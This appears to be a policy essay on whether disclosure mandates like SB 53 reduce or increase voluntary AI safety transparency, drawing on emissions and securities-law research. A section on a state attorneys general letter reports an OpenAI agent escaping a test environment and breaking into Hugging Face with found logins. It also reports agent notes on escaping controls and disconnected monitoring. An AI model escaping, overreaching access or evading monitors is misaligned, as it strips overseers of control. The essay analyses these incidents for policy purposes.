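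From 2010, the United States also required thousands of large facilities to report their greenhouse gas emissions. According to Christensen and colleagues, Tomar found that facilities whose figures had mostly been unavailable elsewhere cut their emissions by 7.9%. Operators seem to have learned from the new data how their facilities compared with similar plants. Yang, Muller and Liang (2021), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*, examined the same programme, and Muller (2024), in *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants*, cited that study as evidence that disclosure laws can change how power plants operate. These results favour compulsory reporting as a way to reduce pollution, but the operator of a cleaner power plant might still tell the public less than before about matters the programme doesn't cover.

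### British companies that already reported their emissions

In 2013 the United Kingdom made listed companies include their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many had already disclosed them voluntarily, mainly through the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), a questionnaire that more than 500 large investors asked companies to complete. AI developers that published safety frameworks before SB 53 were in a similar position.

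The three studies that Christensen and colleagues reviewed found that affected companies reduced their emissions by 10% to 18%. One of them, Jouvenot and Krueger's *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure* (2019), estimated a reduction of about 16% and found that companies achieved it through costly changes to their operations.

In *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, Grewal studied only companies that had disclosed their emissions before they had to. After the mandate, the British companies cut their emissions by 11.8% relative to voluntary disclosers in other countries. The result was similar when Grewal compared them with private British companies, which the rule did not cover. The law made little difference to what the public knew about these companies' emissions, but it gave the companies more information about their rivals.

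Suppose ten companies publish their emissions voluntarily and one of them has the third-lowest figure. A law then forces another ten to publish, and eight of those have lower emissions than it does. The company falls from third of ten to eleventh of twenty, although its own emissions haven't changed. Grewal found that the companies whose rankings worsened more later made larger cuts, especially if they saw their emissions as a risk to their reputation. Companies in industries with high emissions also cut more, apparently because they expected stricter regulation to follow.

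The British rule could also provide a good test of crowding out. It covers the emissions that a company produces itself (Scope 1) and those from the energy it buys (Scope 2). It leaves out emissions elsewhere in the company's supply chain (Scope 3), so companies that reported those did so voluntarily. A researcher could check whether British companies continued to give CDP their Scope 3 figures as often as similar foreign companies did. Grewal's estimates don't answer this because they measure emissions rather than disclosure. *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains* examines Scope 3, but it too measures the rule's effect on companies' carbon footprints.

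Indirect evidence suggests that investors still wanted the voluntary reports. Grewal notes that in 2019 a group of 88 investors and 20 activist organisations pressed 700 companies that had not disclosed environmental information through CDP. The campaign was not specific to Britain, so it doesn't show whether British companies met this demand.

### Mandates that increased disclosure

Ioannou and Serafeim's 2017 study offers more direct evidence. They matched companies in four countries that had introduced sustainability reporting mandates before 2011 (China, Denmark, Malaysia and South Africa) with similar companies elsewhere. After the mandates, the affected companies disclosed more, and the quality of their disclosures improved. Christensen and colleagues report that these companies also became more likely to hire an outside firm to check their reports or to adopt recognised reporting guidelines.

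The extra checks are the best evidence of crowding in, because companies chose to pay for them. The rise in disclosure is harder to interpret, since it combines what the law required with anything companies added. Even so, these mandates let a company explain its non-compliance instead of reporting, so most companies could easily have avoided much of the new disclosure. Ioannou and Serafeim described the result as a race to the top.

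Governments tend to pass these laws when the public has started to care about the subject, and that concern could have made companies more open anyway. Matching companies by characteristics such as size doesn't rule out that explanation. The results are also averages, and they come from countries where many companies may have started from a low level of disclosure. A similar rise would be less likely among AI developers that already published long system cards.

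The European Union passed its non-financial reporting directive in 2014. It applied to large companies with more than 500 employees from the 2017 financial year and let them choose their reporting framework. About two-thirds of the affected companies already reported voluntarily, according to Grewal. Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann (2022), in *Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate*, found that companies increased their social and environmental activities in response, beginning before the directive applied.

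A comparison of 2016 with 2018 would therefore miss whatever companies began in 2015, as well as any promises they removed during the waiting period so that a regulator would not read them.

Companies don't always start reporting more before a new law requires it. In 2022 the EU adopted a stricter law, the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD), which would have covered many more companies. Kosi and Relard (2023) found no increase in voluntary reporting among the companies that the CSRD would cover for the first time. Companies already subject to the older directive did improve their reports after the EU announced and passed the new one. They already had staff and systems for reporting, so improving their reports probably cost them less than a first report would have cost the other companies.

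### Leaders and laggards

A mandate can improve the average report while the best reports get worse. Suppose eight companies each publish one useful figure and two publish ten each. A law then leads the eight to publish four each, while the two cut back to six each. The average rises from 2.8 figures per company to 4.4, but readers lose four figures from each of the two most informative companies. If those companies also have the riskiest operations, the public could be worse off.

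There is little evidence that leading companies' conduct worsened. The British companies in Grewal's study had been among the more open ones, and they reduced their emissions. The EU directive had stronger effects on companies that had previously spent little on social and environmental activities, according to Christensen and colleagues. This suggests that laggards changed more than leaders, but not that leaders got worse.

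Investors also seem to have treated earlier disclosure as an advantage. *Carbon disclosure, greenhouse gas emissions and market value of FTSE 350 firms* (2024) found that the British carbon rule benefited the market value of large listed companies that had already disclosed voluntarily. Christensen and colleagues report that share prices fell on average at news that the EU's 2014 directive was likely to pass, but fell less, or even rose, at companies that already disclosed more and performed better. Under a mandate, companies may no longer stand out just by publishing a report, as happened to the small American companies that Cabezon studied, but good reports can also become easier to recognise.

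Companies that start reporting only when the law requires it may give readers less than the law intended. Among large listed European companies, reports became harder to read at those that started only when the 2014 directive forced them to, but not at those that had started earlier by choice. The gap between buying and selling prices for the late starters' shares also widened, which suggests that their new reports left investors more uncertain. The comparison covers only 37 late starters and 40 early ones, and difficult prose is a rough measure of boilerplate, since a precise technical report can also be hard to read.

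More importantly, this comparison follows each company from before its first report to afterwards, so it can't show whether companies that started reporting before the mandate cut back after it. The main comparison also excludes companies that reported throughout the period, because they have no earlier year without a report. These companies are the closest match for the AI developers most likely to exceed the legal minimum.

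Christensen and colleagues give reasons why companies with valuable brands might react strongly to a mandate, and reasons why they might not. These companies have the most to lose from reporting a bad figure. But they are often good performers that already disclose a lot, in which case the mandate would change little for them. Neither argument settles whether they would keep publishing optional details.

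A company that leads in disclosure may not lead in performance. In 2017 the United Kingdom made employers publish the gap between men's and women's average pay. Huang and Lu compared the results with what companies had disclosed voluntarily two years before. According to Christensen and colleagues, the companies with the smallest pay gaps had disclosed the least, whereas the unraveling models predict that they would disclose the most. Perhaps these companies felt little pressure to explain themselves. Likewise, an AI developer's unusually long system cards don't prove that its models are unusually safe. If the developer shortened them after a mandate, the public would lose information regardless of the quality of its safety work.

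### When the EU narrowed its rules

Removing a mandate also tests its effect on voluntary reporting. If companies reported only because the law made them, they should stop when it no longer applies. They could even disclose less than before the law if the mandate had weakened their own reasons to report, much as the parents in Haifa kept arriving late after the day-care centres dropped the fine. But a mandate can also leave behind trained staff, working systems and readers who expect the next report, as seems to have happened at many European banks after the stress tests.

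The first companies published reports under the CSRD in 2025. The EU soon decided that it had asked too much of too many companies. Its "stop the clock" measure gave companies due to report later two more years to prepare. It then passed the Omnibus I Directive, which took effect on March 18, 2026, according to Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026).

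The CSRD now covers EU companies only if they have more than 1,000 employees and net turnover above €450 million. Companies of that size that have not yet reported must start in 2028. Companies that were already reporting but fall below the new thresholds must continue until the financial year that starts on or after January 1, 2027 (Linklaters, 2026), though their countries may exempt them for the 2025 and 2026 financial years (Mondaq, *The Omnibus saga comes to an end for now*). Member states have until March 19, 2027 to write the main changes into national law, and some have still not done so for the original CSRD.

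The EU also reduced what companies must report. On July 3, 2026, the European Commission adopted simplified reporting standards and a voluntary standard for companies outside the CSRD. Both have since become law, according to XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law* and *Voluntary sustainability standard and value chain cap enter EU law*. Companies covered by the CSRD still need an outside firm to check their reports, but only to a limited standard. Omnibus I removed the option to require a stricter check later, as The Brussels Times reported in *Corporate sustainability reports face scrutiny as EU drafts oversight standards* (2026).

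The best evidence so far on what companies do when reporting isn't required comes from a delay in national laws. The accounting firm EY followed up the first 200 companies to publish CSRD reports in 2025. By March 31, 2026, 196 of them had published again, including 94 with no legal obligation to do so, according to EY's *CSRD Barometer 2026* (2026). Many companies also paid voluntarily for an outside check.

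The 98% continuation rate comes from a sample that favours a high rate. These were the earliest companies to publish in the first year, so they were probably among the best prepared and most willing. The 94 had no duty to report under the CSRD mainly because their governments had been slow to adopt it, and the companies may have expected the duty to arrive soon. Some may still have had to publish a simpler report under national rules based on the 2014 directive. Those companies would have volunteered only the additional detail of the newer standards, which would make them a useful example of disclosure above a legal minimum.

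The second round of reports was shorter on average. EY attributes this to companies streamlining their reports while providing deeper and more consistent data. That may be right, but EY earns fees from checking and advising on such reports, and a lower page count could mean that companies cut either repetition or substance. The same problem will arise with AI system cards, since a shorter card might be easier to use or might leave out the results that experts most wanted.

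Surveys suggest that many companies released from the CSRD plan to keep reporting. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the software company osapiens surveyed 403 senior managers at companies with at least 1,000 employees. It expected 24% of the companies, or about 97, to fall outside the CSRD, according to its *Majority of European Companies Continue Sustainability Reporting After the Omnibus*. The vast majority of these planned to keep collecting and reporting their data, ESG Dive reported. But osapiens sells software for this work, and most of the managers ran departments that depend on this work. Companies that continue reporting may also disclose less than before.

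Companies were less eager to report when they could postpone a duty they had not yet faced. In a PwC survey of 496 companies, roughly 40% of those planning to comply with the CSRD intended to use the two-year delay, according to Sustainability Online's *Many firms deriving added-value from sustainability reporting, despite CSRD recalibration*. Some may publish a less formal report in the meantime. Still, the contrast with EY's sample is consistent with the first report costing more than later ones, and with Kosi and Relard's finding that newcomers did not start early.

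Some companies outside the CSRD will continue to collect data because their customers need it. Linklaters advises them to keep building their reporting systems, since large companies still covered by the law will ask their suppliers for information. Omnibus I does limit what those large companies can demand from smaller suppliers. A report prepared to meet these requests is legally voluntary, but it results partly from the mandate.

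A fuller test will come in 2028, when companies would normally publish their reports for the 2027 financial year. By then, the smaller first-wave companies will no longer have to report anywhere in the EU. Researchers will need to start from a list of those companies and look for each one's report, because a sample of published reports leaves out any company that has stopped reporting. EFRAG, which drafts the EU's standards, used such a sample when it analysed 905 reports for the 2025 financial year, according to its *State of Play 2026 Report Now Available* (2026).

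### Keeping quiet about climate goals

Some companies may set climate goals but not publicise them, a practice known as greenhushing. Customers or investors might sue a company that misses a goal it announced, and politicians who oppose climate policy might attack it for having one. In the disclosure models, these risks raise the cost of publishing even though the company's environmental performance is unchanged.

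Research on corporate reputation makes this fear plausible. A good social and environmental record often protects a company's share price when something goes wrong. But according to Christensen and colleagues, that record can become a disadvantage if the problem arises in an area the company had promoted as a strength. A company that has said little about its emissions therefore has less to lose from a bad year.

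It is much harder to establish how many companies stay quiet for this reason. Silence looks the same whether a company is hiding its goal, has abandoned it or never had one. Researchers can survey managers, but those who fear publicity may not answer, and a manager who skips a press release may count as silent even if the goal is on the company's website. Fewer mentions of climate in speeches and advertisements are no better evidence, because companies may have moved the same information to their compulsory annual reports, where a determined reader could still find it.

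Even reliable evidence of greenhushing would not show that disclosure mandates cause it. The lawsuits and political attacks that companies fear can follow a voluntary announcement in a country with no reporting law. A mandate might even help a company by letting it tell critics that the law required the disclosure. A mandate is more likely to make companies say less if it comes with penalties that also apply to voluntary statements, as SB 53's ban on misleading claims does.

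The most convincing test would compare what companies disclose in confidence with what they tell the public. For AI, California's Office of Emergency Services could make part of that comparison using the confidential summaries it receives, whereas outside researchers can see only the public disclosures.

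## Does legal liability make companies say less, or say it more vaguely?

Companies that keep quiet about their climate goals may be afraid of lawsuits. The disclosure models include this fear only as another deterrent to publishing. But some statements carry more legal risk than others, so a company can change its wording instead of saying nothing. In some areas of law, people can also sue a company over what it left out.

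Suppose a developer plans to retest every model within 30 days of release and expects to miss the deadline one time in ten. If each miss would cost it 50 in penalties, legal fees and bad publicity, publishing the plan would cost 5 on average. A promise to retest "promptly" might go wrong only one time in a hundred, for an average cost of 0.5. The precise promise is therefore worth making only if the extra trust it earns from readers is worth more than 4.5. If the promises had no legal force and a miss cost only 10 in bad publicity, that threshold would fall to 0.9. Legal enforcement can therefore make a developer's promises vaguer even when its safety work stays the same.

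A true statement can also create legal risk if it admits a danger. If a developer publishes a test in which its model helped to plan a cyberattack, a future plaintiff can use the result as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. Vaguer wording offers less protection against this risk, so the developer may be tempted to leave the result out altogether.

But a company that hides a problem may face a worse lawsuit when the problem becomes public. So whether liability reduces disclosure depends on whether speaking or staying silent is riskier. American securities law has changed both risks several times, and researchers have measured how companies responded.

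### Forecasts after the 1995 safe harbour

In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, partly because it feared that shareholder lawsuits were discouraging managers from talking about the future. The Act created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as profit forecasts. A company whose forecast turns out wrong can avoid liability if it issued the forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" about what might change the result.

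*The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer hardware, software and pharmaceutical companies. After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 limited liability for forecasts, more of these companies issued forecasts of earnings or sales, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies that had faced a greater risk of lawsuits, as one would expect if liability had been holding them back. The forecasts were about as accurate as before.

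An earlier draft of the study compared 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996. According to Newswise (1998), it found some evidence that the later forecasts were also more detailed, particularly at computer and software companies. Managers seemed more willing to give a narrow range once a missed forecast was less likely to lead to a lawsuit.

SEC staff talked to companies, reviewed filings and concluded that neither the quality nor the quantity of forward-looking disclosure had significantly improved. About two and a half years after the Act, Rosen argued in a law journal that the safe harbour had "wholly failed" to produce more of it. Johnson and colleagues may have found an improvement partly because they chose industries that attract a lot of shareholder lawsuits, and an effect there could be hard to see across the whole market. The change they found between the two years they compared could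 also reflect the technology boom, although a boom wouldn't obviously explain why the companies most at risk of lawsuits changed the most.

### When silence became safer too

Another legal change had the opposite effect. In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, made it harder for shareholders to bring these cases. They had to present facts strongly suggesting that managers had been "deliberately reckless", while recklessness was enough elsewhere. The number of class actions fell 50% more in those states than in the rest of the country.

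*Company lawsuit risk may be disagreeable to its execs but benefits investors* (American Accounting Association, 2019) describes a study by Joel Houston and three co-authors that matched 467 companies in the nine states with 467 similar companies elsewhere. Before the ruling, the two groups issued forecasts about equally often. Three years after it, companies in the nine states averaged 2.5 forecasts a year, while the others averaged 3.5. Companies in the nine states also became about 6% less likely to issue any forecast. Other legal changes produced a similar pattern.

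| Legal change | Threat of lawsuits | Forecasts by affected companies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour (1995) | Fell for forecasts with adequate warnings | Rose in high-technology industries |
| Ninth Circuit ruling (1999) | Fell in nine western states | Fell |
| Nevada company law (2001) | Fell for Nevada companies | Fell |
| Supreme Court ruling on what shareholders must show (2007) | Rose again in the nine states | Rose |
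| *Morrison* ruling, which ended American lawsuits over shares bought on foreign exchanges (2010) | Fell for companies whose shares also trade abroad | Fell more where more of the shares traded abroad |

The 1995 safe harbour stands out because it reduced liability but was followed by more forecasts. The most likely reason is that it protected only companies that made forecasts. The Ninth Circuit ruling covered omissions as well as misstatements, so it also made staying silent safer.

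Suppose publishing a forecast costs a company 4 by informing its rivals and another 4 in expected lawsuits, while silence costs 10 in expected lawsuits. The company publishes, because 8 is less than 10. A safe harbour that halves the legal cost of publishing lowers the total to 6, which strengthens the incentive to publish. If a ruling instead halves the legal costs of both publishing and silence, publishing costs 6 and silence costs 5, so the company stops publishing forecasts.

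SB 53 makes developers liable for silence only on the subjects it lists. A developer has no duty to post an outside evaluator's full report on its website, but it might be liable for a misleading statement about that report. Beyond the required disclosures, speaking is therefore riskier than silence, and the American forecasts are a poor guide to how developers will respond.

Being sued may also lead a company to say less. *Carrot or Stick?* (Nelson and Pritchard, 2014) cites a 2009 study by Rogers and Van Buskirk, which found that companies reduced their disclosure just after shareholders sued them. It also cites evidence that American companies issue fewer forecasts than Canadian ones, which face fewer lawsuits. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the Ninth Circuit study deserves more weight than this comparison, but the net effect of liability isn't the same everywhere.

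### What happened to warnings when the SEC required them

Nelson and Pritchard's study is about the warnings that companies attach to their forecasts, known as risk factors. From 1996 these were voluntary for most companies, but a company with good warnings could use the safe harbour. In December 2005 the SEC made most listed companies publish them every year. AI safety frameworks also went from voluntary to mandatory.

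Nelson and Pritchard estimated each company's chance of a shareholder class action in each year from facts such as its size and share returns. They then followed two groups from 1996 to 2010. The high-risk group was 181 companies that had ranked in the top tenth for lawsuit risk in at least one year before the mandate. The average chance of a lawsuit in that top tenth was 13% a year. The low-risk group was 112 companies whose chance had never risen above 1.5%. The table gives medians, with word counts converted from the logarithms in the paper.

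| | High-risk, 1996–2004 | High-risk, 2005–2010 | Low-risk, 1996–2004 | Low-risk, 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of warnings, in words | 2,250 | 5,400 | 240 | 2,600 |
| Repetition from the year before (1 = identical) | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Repetition in management's discussion of results | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Years of education needed to follow the warnings | 21.4 | 21.7 | 23.0 | 20.9 |

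The mandate most affected companies at low risk of being sued, which wrote much longer warnings in somewhat plainer language. High-risk companies' warnings also kept growing, and they were still significantly longer than those of low-risk companies after Nelson and Pritchard allowed for other differences.

The high-risk companies began to repeat themselves slightly more, which could be a sign of dilution. But repetition increased at least as much in management's discussion of the company's results, a part of the annual report that the new rule did not affect. Companies seem to have been reusing more text in general, so the mandate probably didn't cause the increase.

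Companies added warnings when their risk of a lawsuit increased, but didn't remove them when it decreased. Keeping an old warning takes almost no effort, and it might still help in court. If AI developers reason the same way, liability could make their lists of possible dangers longer and less informative every year.

Nelson and Pritchard also tested whether the warnings were informative to investors. Before the mandate, high-risk companies with longer warnings tended to have larger swings in their share prices over the following year, as expected if the warnings described real risks. This was not true of low-risk companies. After the mandate, the difference between the two groups was no longer statistically significant.

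The safe harbour gave the high-risk companies a reason to write good warnings, because its protection depends on their quality. One court had refused protection to a company whose warnings stayed the same while its risks changed. A company that feared a lawsuit could therefore protect itself by disclosing more. AI developers lack this incentive, because SB 53's exception for statements made in good faith doesn't grow stronger when they publish more.

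### A mandate that made companies more willing to speak

The 2005 mandate also increased a kind of disclosure that it didn't require. Allen Huang, Jianghua Shen and Amy Zang compared companies that published risk factors only once the SEC required it with companies that had already been doing so. The companies that had waited went on to include more forward-looking statements in their annual reports. Huang (2021), *How Companies Can Protect Against Securities Class Action Lawsuits*, attributes this to managers seeing the compulsory warnings as a form of "insurance" for their forecasts.

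This is crowding in, and it happened because the mandate reduced the legal risk of speaking. HKUST (2022), Huang and Zang's university, reports that the effect was particularly strong at companies that shareholders had sued before. That supports the insurance explanation, because a general increase in openness would not obviously be larger at those companies.

Most of the extra statements were optimistic, and the number of pessimistic ones hardly changed. Huang notes that optimistic statements are more likely to lead to lawsuits, so the protection was more useful to managers with good news. The study still found that investors were better informed afterwards. However, an AI developer with similar protection might publish more reassurance about its safeguards, even though the public most needs to hear about the tests that went badly.

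### Do courts reward boilerplate?

Congress and the SEC both told companies that boilerplate warnings were not enough. The law firm Katten says it is well settled that a warning is inadequate if it could apply to any company. But judges and officials have to decide what counts as boilerplate, and they have often decided in favour of the companies that wrote it.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled explicitly on a company's warnings. It measured specificity by counting the names, places, dates and amounts in the warnings. Judges were 13.7% less likely to find warnings inadequate in the least specific quarter than in the most specific quarter, and 7.6% less likely in the longest quarter than in the shortest.

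When the judges rejected a company's warnings, it was most often because the company had left out an important risk. A broad warning covers more risks, so it is less likely to omit one that matters. One judge accepted a company's wording because it was almost identical to wording that an appeals court had approved. Another cited the length of Motorola's warnings, which ran to more than eight pages.

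SEC staff gave companies another reason to use similar wording. In the same study, they were less likely to write to a company about its warnings if those warnings used phrases common in its industry. They asked companies to add a risk factor in 57 letters and to remove a risk factor in only seven.

This evidence covers only cases that reached a ruling, and companies with specific warnings may have been sued only when the case against them was strong. That would make specific warnings look less protective than they are. Nelson and Pritchard found that fear of lawsuits made warnings better, but they measured how much a company updated its text each year. A company can rewrite its warnings every year without naming anyone or anything, so the two findings may not conflict. Both studies indicate that liability gives companies a reason to write longer warnings.

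Choi, Gulati, Liu and Pritchard read the Covid-19 warnings that 3,000 companies filed between January 2020 and the end of 2023. They found that companies widely copied the first warnings to appear, which produced a considerable amount of boilerplate, according to the law firm Allen Matkins. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang found in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?* that share prices also came to react less to new risk factors, according to the 2018 study.

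Liability sometimes favours candour, because boilerplate doesn't always protect a company. According to an article in the National Law Review, generic warnings about an industry's common risks won't support a fraud claim, but presenting a risk as merely possible can, if the company knows that the risk has already materialised. By the same logic, a developer might be breaking SB 53's ban on misleading statements if it had watched its model deceive the people monitoring it but wrote only that the model "could" do so.

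A safety framework contains both warnings and promises, and vague wording makes each legally safer for the company, because a broad warning covers more outcomes and a broad promise is harder to break. California officials also have only a few large developers' frameworks to compare. If the Attorney General accepted one company's wording, the others would have a good reason to copy it.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

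The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 was about the meaning of a promise in OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the framework's "high" level of cybersecurity risk. The framework requires special safeguards for models at that level, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.

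The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke its own framework by releasing the model without those safeguards (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). If it did, it probably also broke SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with their frameworks.

OpenAI denied this and said it was confident it had complied with the law. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only for models that combine high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said tests and its own experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's system card.

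Critics were unconvinced. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on substitute tests.

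California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. Even if OpenAI misread the sentence, SB 53's good-faith exception for statements might protect its claim that it had complied, provided that the claim was reasonable. The exception does not cover the separate duty to follow the framework. If the explanation in the system card amounted to a material change to the framework, OpenAI would also have had to publish a new version with a justification within 30 days.

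The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published a named risk level and a consequence for reaching it, and Altman had announced that the model had reached it. If the framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards", the Midas Project would have had little to check. Other developers could reasonably conclude that publishing a measurable trigger makes accusations more likely.

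But vagueness didn't protect OpenAI either. The disputed sentence could be read two ways, and OpenAI had to defend its reading in public after the release. A sentence stating clearly that both conditions must apply would have prevented the complaint and told readers more. Liability can therefore push a company toward precision when it is sure what it intends to do, but pushes it toward vagueness when it isn't, for example because nobody can yet measure autonomy well.

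Readers can look for dilution in the wording of later versions of the framework. Stating that the safeguards depend on both conditions, and naming the test for autonomy, would make the promise narrower but easier to check. Replacing the trigger with a general judgement by the company's experts would dilute it.

### Anthropic's two frameworks

Anthropic has put its binding promises and its voluntary ones in separate documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it describes as its compliance framework for SB 53 and other regulatory requirements. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains voluntary and sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law.

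This arrangement could relocate firm promises from the binding document to the voluntary policy. Anthropic could then change or delete such a promise without giving the justification that SB 53 requires. Its argument that the law prevents quiet backsliding therefore holds only for the binding document.

Judging by Anthropic's Transparency Hub in July 2026, the binding document has a longer list of risks than the voluntary policy. It covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them; and harmful manipulation, which as such isn't among the catastrophic risks that SB 53 defines. The thresholds in the voluntary policy cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and, unlike the binding list, the automation of research in key fields such as AI development.

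A longer list can still contain weaker promises. Anthropic says its voluntary policy has thresholds that map to "required" security and deployment measures, while its binding framework sets out a tiered system for evaluating models and explains the company's "approach" to mitigations. We would expect this difference if lawyers had softened the enforceable document, but two short descriptions are weak evidence. A proper test would compare the two documents risk by risk and check which one commits the company to a particular action at a particular threshold.

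Another, more favourable explanation for the split is that a second document lets a company publish ambitious promises it isn't sure of keeping. With only one document, it would have to decide whether each promise was worth the legal risk, and it might leave the uncertain ones out. The public gets promises that the state can't enforce, but that might not otherwise have been published. Whether this counts as crowding out depends on what Anthropic would have done with one document.

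SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers the voluntary policy too. If Anthropic said it was following a voluntary safeguard when it knew it wasn't, the Attorney General could have a case.

### The attorneys general's letter

Candour can also create legal risk under laws unrelated to disclosure. On August 3, 2026, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Altman about an incident in July, when an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They warned that OpenAI might have violated consumer-protection, data-privacy and other laws "based on facts already in the public record" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026).

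The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of documents and to stop internal tests that prompt its models to attempt advanced hacking. Their letter took its description of those tests from OpenAI's own published account of the incident. It also quoted that account when demanding records about models using login details they had found online. A company lawyer could fairly tell colleagues that their blog post had shown the states what to ask for.

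But many of the most damaging facts came from elsewhere. Hugging Face had published a technical report describing more than 17,000 actions by the agent. The BBC had reported that the agent found four logins that gave it access to other services. The letter's evidence that OpenAI had received earlier warnings came from Reuters, and included notes in which an agent had apparently told future versions of itself how to escape OpenAI's controls, and tests in which monitoring systems had been disconnected.

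OpenAI would have gained little by staying silent, because the victim had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI, and journalists had sources who knew about the earlier warnings. The states would probably have written much the same letter without OpenAI's post, and hiding the incident would have left the company in a worse position. The legal risk of publishing depends partly on who else could reveal the information, and publishing adds little risk if an outside victim already knows.

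A company has less reason to disclose a problem that only it has seen, such as a dangerous result in an internal test, because publishing it creates a public record that would not otherwise exist. Staying silent delays the legal risk but doesn't remove it, since the company can't assume that an unpublished finding will stay private once an investigation begins. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to preserve internal concerns and recommendations about safeguards for its tests.

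A company could also protect itself by investigating its products less. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, a theoretical paper, shows that some companies would do this if they had to disclose every result, because they could no longer publish the good ones and suppress the rest. The paper reaches the same conclusion when companies are liable only for negligence. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments and their results, so a cautious developer might run fewer optional tests and so have less to disclose voluntarily. The public wouldn't see a decline in candour, because there would be no hidden results to compare with the published ones.

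### Are SB 53's penalties too small to matter?

One reply is that SB 53 creates too little liability to change what companies write, because it caps fines and has a good-faith exception. Shareholder lawsuits cost companies far more. Huang's figures for the decade to 2019 add up to 730 settlements worth about $33.7 billion, an average of about $46 million each. If liability of that size didn't stop American companies from issuing forecasts and long warnings, a much smaller threat shouldn't stop a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars from publishing safety information.

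The reply is convincing about the fine. If a developer has a one in ten chance of breaking a promise and the Attorney General would pursue one breach in five, a maximum fine of $1 million makes the expected penalty at most $20,000, which is negligible for a large developer. Bad publicity is the bigger threat, and the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex brought some without any enforcement action.

SB 53's good-faith exception is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on what the company believed and whether that belief was reasonable. In securities law, a court can usually dismiss a claim about a forecast early if the company gave adequate warnings, without examining what its managers believed. A company that didn't give adequate warnings may still have a defence based on its state of mind, but it could first have to hand over internal documents at considerable expense. SB 53's exception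 is closer to the second defence. An honest developer would probably win, but perhaps only after an investigation it very much wanted to avoid.

Neither the exception nor the cap limits liability under other laws. The 15 attorneys general, who did not include California's, relied on consumer-protection and privacy statutes. A developer's lawyers will think about every court where someone might quote a document. In *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025), the law firm ZwillGen tells developers that misleading statements may now bring civil liability and that legal teams should assess which test results they can safely withhold. It also warns against excessive redaction and says that existing documents may need to be more specific to comply.

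Liability is therefore likely to deter some disclosures more than others. A test result describes something that has already happened, so a developer that reports it accurately has a good defence under SB 53, though not necessarily under other laws. A promise about future safeguards carries more legal risk, because a developer can make it honestly and still break it. If liability is changing what AI developers publish, the change should appear first in the thresholds and commitments of their binding frameworks, and later in the test results in their system cards.

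## How strong were the incentives for AI transparency before the laws?

A mandate can crowd out only what companies would have published without it. Before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a few large AI developers published a good deal of safety evidence, while others published very little. Several developers had begun to disclose less, some had broken promises to publish, and there was little sign that ordinary users minded.

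### Three editions of a transparency index

The best record of the trend is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about its flagship model. The questions cover the resources used to build the model, such as training data and computing power; the model itself, including its risks; and how people use it and what the company does about misuse.

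For the first edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in October 2023, researchers searched for public information on ten companies, which scored an average of 37 points. Six months later, they instead asked 14 companies to submit reports on the same questions, and the average rose to 58, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that much of the rise came from facts that companies first made public in those reports.

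In the third edition, from December 2025, the average score for 13 companies fell to 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest so far. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Two researchers scored every answer independently and agreed 89% of the time. Companies could then correct mistakes or add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. The index therefore partly measures how much effort a company puts into answering.

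| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Average of these five | 38 | 50 | 38 |
| IBM | not scored | 64 | 95 |
| xAI | not scored | not scored | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |

### How much of the fall was real?

About two-thirds of the drop from 58 to 40.7 came from scoring a different set of companies. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and five companies that had averaged a little over 60 in 2024 were missing. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to 49.

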